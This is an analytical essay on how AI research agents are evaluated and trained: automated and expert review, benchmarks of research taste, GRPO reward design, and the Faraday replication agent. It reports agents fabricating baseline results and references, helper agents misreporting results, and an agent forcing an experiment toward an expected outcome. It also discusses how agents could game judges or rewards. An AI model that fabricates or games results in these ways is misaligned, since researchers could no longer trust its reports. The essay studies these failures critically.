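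### What reviewers found in the code and logs

Zhang and colleagues next had all three agents review every paper with read-only access to its code and logs. Claude Code's average fell to 4.60. Codex fell from 4.93 to 4.51, and Kimi Code from 4.24 to 3.38. People then compared each paper with its files and found these problems:

| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
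|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Kimi Code sometimes reported results for baselines it had never run, which someone reading only the paper could hardly have detected. Codex reported its work much more honestly, but many of its papers were small pilot studies. A careful reader could have noticed that weakness, and the bad references, without seeing any code. So a lack of information was only part of the automated reviewer's problem.

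The fall in scores only roughly measures the value of seeing the code, because the two rounds used different reviewers and instructions. Zhang and colleagues also didn't put any human papers through the second round, so we don't know how strict its reviewers were. Human papers have similar faults, though perhaps less often. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a system that reruns researchers' released code, and in one case the researchers' paper stated a setting that their code did not use. Even without human papers for comparison, Zhang and colleagues are probably right that none of the 117 papers reaches the standard of a top conference, given the problems they found.

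Both kinds of automated review also gave papers credit for being honest about negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count as a strength. If these reviews were used as a training reward, an agent could learn to write candid papers about experiments that weren't worth running. *FactReview* (2026) describes a reviewer that runs the code and looks up references before writing its review. These checks would catch many invented results, but they wouldn't stop an agent from being rewarded for honest, trivial ones.

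Human reviewers who don't know that an AI wrote a paper avoid one source of bias, but a developer can exploit their inconsistency by submitting many papers. If each weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance. An announcement that a conference has accepted an AI's paper means little unless the developer also reports how many it submitted. AI Scientist-v2's developers reported that their automated research system had three papers submitted to a 2025 workshop, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold.

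### Asking the people who did the original research

A reviewer who has spent months on the same question should be much harder to impress with a polished paper. Kirgis and colleagues used such reviewers in their shadow evaluations, in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other was how to detect, without the right answers, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

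The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. They also had $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and the open web, where the original findings had not yet appeared. The researchers who wrote the two submissions graded the agents' papers as they would for a conference. They gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the detection paper 1 ("strong reject").

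The detection review shows the value of an expert judge. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original submission, called this "proof by example". He also recognised that the detector the agent proposed instead was an existing method, or part of one, which a reviewer from another field might have missed.

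Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' records and identified five failure modes:

- **Poor judgement about publishable research.** The agents drew broad negative conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When reviewers criticised an experiment, the agents added caveats or narrowed the claim and rarely designed a better test.
- **Too little backtracking.** The detection agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again.
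- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- **Instruction drift.** Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the authors later found. The Stanford reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited those recommendations in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a reward for training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked as accurate as the agents' own reviewer.

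Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Helper agents misreported results in five cases, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five. This is a much better record than Claude Code's in ResearchArena, although the models, instructions and budgets all differed.

### Two papers and two interested graders

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate had been right, both papers would still have failed 49% of the time. The low scores are more informative than the number of failures, because neither paper came close to a weak acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the detection question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. It made many of the same mistakes, though it used up its whole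 model budget in just over two days. This makes it less likely that the first harness caused the mistakes, but it is only weak evidence of how agents would do on other questions.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. They were also co-authors of the shadow-evaluation study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The personality review shows a trace of the bias one might expect. The grader wrote, in a side comment he would have left out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent could lose marks for a good answer that differs from the grader's own.

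But most of the criticisms don't depend on taste. Anyone can check that the personality paper had no figures showing its results, or that the detection agent wrote its own version of a rival method even though that method's code was public. The agents' own AI reviewer, which had no stake in the original papers, made several of the same objections. Bias might have lowered a score from 3 to 2, but it is hard to believe that it lowered an acceptable paper's score to 1.

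A better test would mix the agent's paper with attempts by human researchers who had the same six days, and hide who wrote which. The agent's writing style might give it away, so an editor would first have to rewrite all the papers in a similar style.

Such evaluations would be hard to run on the scale of a benchmark. AI as Normal Technology reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' records, in addition to the graders' time. Better software may reduce the time needed. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool for reading long agent records and uses one of the shadow evaluations as its example.

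### Choosing between ideas before any experiment

All of these judges assess research after the agent has spent its budget. A judge that could pick the better of two ideas in advance would save much of that money and could guide an agent while it works. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can make such choices in AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

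The final benchmark therefore contains only the clearest cases, 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures measure agreement on easy cases, so they are weak evidence of how well people judge research ideas in general.

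Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, but this may be luck. A model that guesses on 92 pairs has an expected score of 50% with a standard error of 5.2 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence of real ability, but both scores come from the same small set of pairs.

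The results for other strong models make luck a more plausible explanation. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents, both scored near chance on these pairs. Being good at other agent tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at this one.

Part of the problem may be fairly easy to fix. Each proposal responded to a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Baig and colleagues told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did anyway. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When the question was hidden, models improved by 17 points on those 18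 pairs.

The researchers' judgements were also hasty. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, 17% came from one researcher's misreading. With a day per proposal, people might agree more often, and the models might do better too. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. An experiment could settle those, though more reading may not.

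Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, SoundnessBench, from 1,099 real research proposals. Most of its labels come from peer reviewers' opinions, which allowed for its size but also introduced some of the inconsistency of peer review.

### Is hindsight harder to game than a metric?

A builder can also wait to see which ideas succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives models research literature up to 2025, has them write proposals, and compares those proposals with papers from 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, six models often chose the same topics as human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

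Supporters of judging research in hindsight argue that it is hard to game because the answer doesn't exist when the model responds. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggests asking a model how to defeat a newly published defence against attacks on AI systems, then comparing its proposal with the attack that later worked. If the model were scored on a fixed metric instead, it could keep adjusting its method to raise the score.

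Like any task built from recent papers, IdeaTaste loses this protection over time, since a model trained in late 2026 may have the answer key in its training data. A model can also raise its chances by writing many proposals or by suggesting whatever is fashionable.

A more basic weakness of hindsight is that it usually measures what researchers chose to do, so a brilliant idea that nobody tried would score badly. *TastyBench* measured good taste by how quickly a paper gains citations, but it says this measure may well be flawed. In IdeaTaste, experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared. This suggests that most of those ideas were weak and not merely overlooked, but the experts were only predicting success, since nobody ran the experiments.

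Running the experiment avoids this dependence on fashion. ResearchGym's scripts give an unfashionable method full credit as soon as it works, and a training algorithm can use that score immediately. A metric is easier to game, but builders can protect it with hidden tests and fresh seeds, and they have no similar fix for a judge that rewards popularity. Running the experiment is therefore the better way to tell whether a method works. It can't show whether the question was worth asking, but hindsight provides at least some evidence about that.

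Builders could also test judges of ideas by running a random sample from a large set of proposals and scoring each judge on how well it predicted which ones worked. This would cost far more than asking ten researchers for their opinions, but the results would not depend on anyone's preferences.

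## Does training in these environments teach research that carries over?

The environments that test discovery best are usually poor places to train, because agents nearly always fail in them. With a pass-or-fail judge, GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all pass or all fail. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability

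P(mixed) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The subtracted terms are the chances that all eight succeed and that all eight fail.

| Success rate | Groups the model can learn from |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 98% | 15% |

*DRIFT* (2026), a paper on training methods, treats success rates between 20% and 80% as the useful range, because at least 83% of groups of eight attempts then include both successes and failures.

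Suppose an agent found something as good as SDPO in 2% of its InnovationEval projects. A group of eight projects would use 24,000 GPU-hours, and it would take about 160,000 GPU-hours to produce each group the model could learn from. Groups of 64 would contain both successes and failures 73% of the time, but each would use eight times as many GPU-hours. Choosing tasks more cleverly would also help only so much, because, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out, no selection method can get a learning signal from a task the model never solves.

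Builders have therefore changed the reward, so that some failures score higher than others, or made the tasks easier. Either change makes training possible but tends to move it away from discovery.

### Credit for an unfinished program

In a Kaggle contest, a program that crashes while loading its data gets no score, and neither does one that trains a good model but saves the predictions in the wrong folder. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward that differs between these two failures. Before each program runs, a second copy of the model inserts print statements after the main steps, with messages such as "loaded data". The training software then searches the program's output for these messages.

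A complete failure scores −10, and each printed message adds 0.1, up to seven messages. A valid entry receives its contest score instead, usually between −1 and 1. This large gap gives the agent little reason to settle for partial credit. The copy of the model that inserts the print statements is not trained, because a model rewarded for its own print statements could learn to print the messages without doing the work.

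Training also favoured programs that finished quickly, because they returned more results per hour. In one contest, the agent settled on a simple classifier that ran in less than a second, although slower methods scored higher. Yang and colleagues corrected for this bias by multiplying each update by the program's running time.

Partial credit improved the best solutions by 22% on average, and the correction for running time improved them by about 4%. Yang and colleagues report that the trained model got the best score on eight of 12 contests, but their table of scores shows only seven. On average, it did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that used a search harness but had no extra training.

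These results show that reinforcement learning can make a small model good at a particular contest. The team trained a separate model for each contest, for one to three days on eight GPUs, so the results don't show that anything carries over. The comparison also favours the trained model, because its score is the best of 128 programs according to the same grader that supplied its reward. The team chose contests in which the small model could already produce a valid entry, so its success rate was never zero.

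Another remedy is to make a hard task easier and then gradually withdraw the help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) does this for reasoning problems by giving the model the first part of a correct solution. The longer this part is, the more often the model succeeds, so the builders can adjust the length until most groups of attempts include both successes and failures. A research environment could do the same with hints about a withheld method. But the agent would mostly practise finishing someone else's idea, and might never learn to think of the first step.

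A third remedy is to use a continuous score, such as accuracy or a rubric average. Exact ties are then rare, so almost every group produces an update, but the updates only help if the scores are reliable.

### Practice on synthetic tasks

Machine-learning tasks are slow to practise on, even with a good reward, because each attempt involves training a model. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the average time to run a program from nearly 200 seconds to under 15 by creating tasks with only 50 to 200 data points.

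Their system takes a real task and changes its subject but keeps its structure. For example, a task classifying animal photos can become one about road damage. A language model invents a hidden rule that determines the right answers, writes a program to generate the data, and runs several baselines of increasing quality. The baselines' scores serve as milestones, so an agent gets partial credit for beating the weaker baselines.

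The team used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models on these tasks, then tested them on real Kaggle contests. The trained models won medals 20% to 67% more often than the same models trained by imitation. They also did better in harnesses they had not trained with. This is good evidence that skills learned on tiny invented datasets carry over to real ones. But agents can do well in Kaggle contests with well-known methods, so these are mostly the skills of a competent engineer.

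Cai and colleagues generated larger tasks and trained by imitation. GPT-5 first proposed 1,000 research topics, then a task and a dataset for each. Software searched for the datasets on Hugging Face, a public repository, and discarded 86 topics that had no match. GPT-5 then wrote starter code and an evaluation for each remaining task, and tried the task once. If the attempt produced an error, GPT-5 either repaired the code or started again. The choice was random because repairs alone tended to preserve a flawed design. This process produced 555 working tasks.

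GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, and smaller models learned to imitate its better attempts. Imitation avoids the problem of unmixed groups, because one success in 256 attempts is enough to provide an example. But on 35% of the tasks, none of GPT-5's attempts beat the baseline. The selection method that worked best kept only attempts that beat the baseline, so this kind of training also leaves out the hardest tasks.

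The students improved at all three sizes:

| Student | Gain in overall MLGym score | MLAgentBench before training | MLAgentBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 5.7% | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 9.1% | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| 14 billion | 5.9% | 0.126 | 0.420 |

MLAgentBench is a separate set of machine-learning design and debugging tasks, with its own code and evaluators. Each score is the average of three evaluation runs, which varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 0.2 on MLAgentBench. On a third benchmark, AutoResearch, the trained models reduced a small language model's loss by 5% on their first attempt, but they did so by choosing better hyperparameters.

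Overlap between the training and test tasks probably doesn't explain the gains. Cai and colleagues found no run of eight words that appeared in both sets, and only six of the 555 synthetic tasks closely resembled a test task. Part of the gain on MLGym may come from familiarity with its format, which the synthetic tasks also use.

How the agents failed gives a better idea of what they learned. Untrained models mostly got stuck repeating edits that didn't work. Trained models escaped these loops and most often failed by submitting results in the wrong format. This is useful progress in debugging and persistence, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their training teaches execution and refinement and does not directly reward exploration or novelty.

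### How Faraday learned to replicate papers

Falck and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt so far to train research judgement directly, by training an agent called Faraday on Replica's figure-replication tasks. Faraday began as Qwen3.6-27B, which before this training did worse in Replica than every other agent tested. In each of 659 training steps, the model attempted ten tasks eight times each, so it went through the 242 training tasks about 27 times.

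The team also set the difficulty in stages. For most of the training, rollouts lasted 30 minutes and Faraday directed a cheaper coding model. Later rollouts lasted an hour, with GPT-5.5 as the coding model. If every rollout had run to its time limit, the experiments would have taken about 5,300 H200-hours, less than the two original InnovationEval agents had combined. This estimate excludes the compute used for judging and for running the language models, but the low total makes small replication tasks attractive for training.

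In the later stages, the reward was the average of three rubric scores. If their errors are independent, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

A single score still doesn't show which decisions mattered. A rollout in the later stages had about 50 turns, and standard GRPO would reinforce an hour-saving insight and a pointless detour equally. Falck and colleagues therefore had the judge assign a weight u to each turn. They then rescaled the weights so that

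Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

where nₖ is the number of tokens in turn k. Suppose a rollout has one turn of 100 tokens and another of 300, and the judge considers the first three times as important per token. The rescaled weights are 2 and 2/3, because 2 × 100 + 2/3 × 300 = 400, the total number of tokens. If the rollout's advantage is 0.6, tokens in the first turn get 1.2 and those in the second get 0.4. The average over all the tokens is still 0.6, so the weights move credit within the rollout without changing the total.

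The judge gave the most credit to turns in the early and middle parts of a rollout, and to turns where Faraday delegated work. When the team removed the weights late in training, the average reward collapsed after about 50 steps. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that the weights made training much more stable. The weights also mean that any errors in how the judge assesses research affect individual decisions as well as the final score.

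### Faraday's results on new papers

The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the tasks. The machine-learning result is weak evidence of carry-over, because Faraday had trained on those tasks. It had never seen the 68 science tasks, which came from fields such as chemistry and weather forecasting. On these, it scored on average 6% higher than Claude and 8% higher than GPT-5.5.

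The untrained model is the cleanest comparison because it used the same harness and coding tool as Faraday. Faraday scored much higher on both sets of tasks, so training must have caused the improvement. The improvement also did not depend on one coding tool. An earlier version of Faraday, trained only with the cheaper coding model, scored higher on the science tasks when the team replaced that model with GPT-5.5.

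Falck and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement from better instructions. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 read Codex's attempts and the judge's comments, then rewrote Codex's prompt. The final prompt correctly described many of Codex's mistakes but hardly raised its score. Training may be better than prompting at getting a model to follow a rule for an hour, which seems to be a different ability from knowing the rule. But the experiment doesn't rule out a prompt that could close the gap, because it tested only one method of writing prompts and used about 1,900 rollouts, compared with more than 50,000 in Faraday's training.

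Some of what Faraday learned looks like good scientific practice. In one task based on the LSTM paper, the network at first failed to train. Faraday's coding agent began to set the weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. Codex on its own pushed the network towards the expected behaviour with a special starting point and extra training objectives, then selected a version that showed it. Falck and colleagues chose this example from tasks on which Faraday had an especially large lead, so it doesn't show how the agent usually behaves.

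Another possible explanation for Faraday's lead is that it learned what the judge scores highly. The judge used in the final comparison had also supplied Faraday's reward over hundreds of training steps, while Claude and GPT-5.5 had no such training. On the training tasks, Faraday led in experimental depth, support for the paper's claim and visual resemblance, but only matched Claude in integrity and in following the paper's method. More thorough experiments are a real improvement, but they may also be an easier way to raise a judge's score.

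The human preference study partly reduces this worry. In blind rankings, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to Claude's 80% of the time and to Codex's 88%. But the study included only cases where the judge gave Faraday a wide lead, and 18 of the 29 tasks came from the training set. Falck and colleagues say the study can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

There is also little evidence about longer projects. With up to eight hours and eight large processors, Faraday beat Claude on five of eight papers. An agent only as good as Claude would win on at least five of the eight 36% of the time by chance.

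### Twenty papers with altered results

Falck and colleagues made 20 more tasks, which they describe as tests of innovation. They chose ten of Replica's figures, five from training papers and five from science papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 invent two variants of each. One variant applied the same claim to a different dataset, and the other changed the claim, usually to its opposite, within the same setting. Claude rewrote the paper's text, the caption and the target figure to match each variant.

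In one example, the original figure shows that training with Adam, a standard optimiser, becomes unstable at some settings without a step called bias correction. One variant is the same claim about images of clothing instead of handwritten digits, and the other is the claim that the step is unnecessary.

The judge preferred Faraday to Codex on 19 of the 20 tasks, which is useful evidence that Faraday's lead doesn't come from memorized published figures. The ten tasks with a new dataset are more convincing evidence of this, and Faraday won at least nine of them.

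The tasks with reversed claims are much harder to interpret. An agent that runs the Adam experiment properly should usually find that bias correction does matter, which contradicts the altered paper. Reporting that result honestly would be good science, but the agent's figure wouldn't resemble the target, which shows a result that nobody obtained. An agent that adjusted the experiment until it matched the false claim might score higher for resemblance. A preference for Faraday therefore doesn't show whether it reported an honest result or adjusted the experiment to fit the claim.

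Falck and colleagues caution that they never validated the judge on these tasks. This is a serious limitation, because the judge's agreement with people was only modest even on ordinary tasks. They also compared Faraday only with Codex, although Claude did better than Codex in the main test.

Even with a perfect judge, these tasks would be a weak test of innovation, because the paper still supplies the method and the expected result. Falck and colleagues say that Faraday innovates better than a frontier model only "in a weak sense". More accurately, Faraday replicates unfamiliar variations well.

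### Is replication a step towards innovation?

Falck and colleagues argue that replication is useful training because agents have to fill the gaps in published papers by experiment, a skill that original research also needs. They add that many human researchers replicate existing results before they do original work.

Evidence from software engineering makes this more plausible. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a model trained on coding tasks improved on six other benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. Four of those benchmarks came out after the team collected the training data. On tasks that only the trained model solved, the untrained one had often missed requirements, tested too narrowly or broken features that used to work. Avoiding these mistakes helps in almost any project, so it makes sense that the improvement would carry over. Training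 on replication could improve research habits in the same way.

Habits alone may not be enough, though. Replica never rewards an agent for thinking of a method, because every task supplies one. In InnovationEval, the agents without SDPO had to choose a promising direction themselves, which takes more than care in running experiments. The analogy with human students is also incomplete, because students read widely, talk to colleagues and try their own ideas while they learn to replicate.

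I expect training to help most where execution is the main obstacle. In ResearchGym, GPT-5 failed to beat any baseline even when given a description of the withheld method. An agent with Faraday's habits might do better there, because it would be more likely to notice and fix a broken experiment. But Falck and colleagues did not test Faraday on any task that withholds the method. Even carry-over to other replication benchmarks, such as PaperBench, is still untested, though they hope that training on more tasks will produce an agent general enough to attempt them.

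### Training on plans and ideas

Other teams have trained models to plan research, which replication leaves out. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research plans without running experiments. They took the research question from a paper's goal and background, and the criteria for judging a plan from the paper's method and experiments. Without this separation, a model could earn reward by rephrasing the question. They estimate that 3.7% of their criteria could be inferred from the question alone, compared with 12% to 34% in earlier datasets.

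Training used the rubric twice. First, the model learned from a copy of itself that could see the rubric, as SDPO's student learns from a teacher that can see error messages. Then GRPO used the rubric scores as its reward. Average scores on five planning benchmarks rose by about five points at each of three model sizes. The training data came from computer science, but the tests included physics and economics, so some of the improvement carried over to other fields.

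The ability to write plans that a language model rates highly carried over, but nobody ran the plans. This is a serious gap because many convincing ideas from language models did not work when human researchers carried them out in earlier studies, as Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*.

Si and colleagues avoided that problem by running every idea. Qwen3-30B proposed ways to improve either the pre-training of a small language model or its post-training on mathematics. Another model wrote the code, and the experiment's result was the reward. Training with GRPO raised the average reward but not the highest one. Qwen3-30B's reasoning became shorter, and it settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement.

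This is the most direct evidence against the hope that rewarding research results will teach discovery. Much of the explanation is that training maximizes the average reward. In the invented task, suppose a safe idea always scores 61, while a bold one scores 60 nine times out of ten and 64 once. The bold idea averages only 60.4, so training favours the safe one. Yet ten attempts at the bold idea would have a 65% chance of reaching 64 at least once. The real environments penalized bold ideas even more. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, an idea whose code failed to run earned zero.

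Si and colleagues got much better results from a search that left the model's weights unchanged. They gave frontier models the results of earlier ideas and asked for improved versions or new ideas. On the mathematics task, the best method raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student entry in a Stanford course that used the same problem. Some of that gain came from careful tuning. Lessons from one environment can also help in another without training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), a model that chose which experiments to run found 11.6% larger gains when it had written knowledge from other environments, and 15.8% larger gains when the knowledge came from the same environment.

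Training could encourage agents to take risks by giving credit only to the best rollout in each group. If scores are noisy, this would also reward luck, so the judge would need to rerun each winner with new random seeds before giving it credit.
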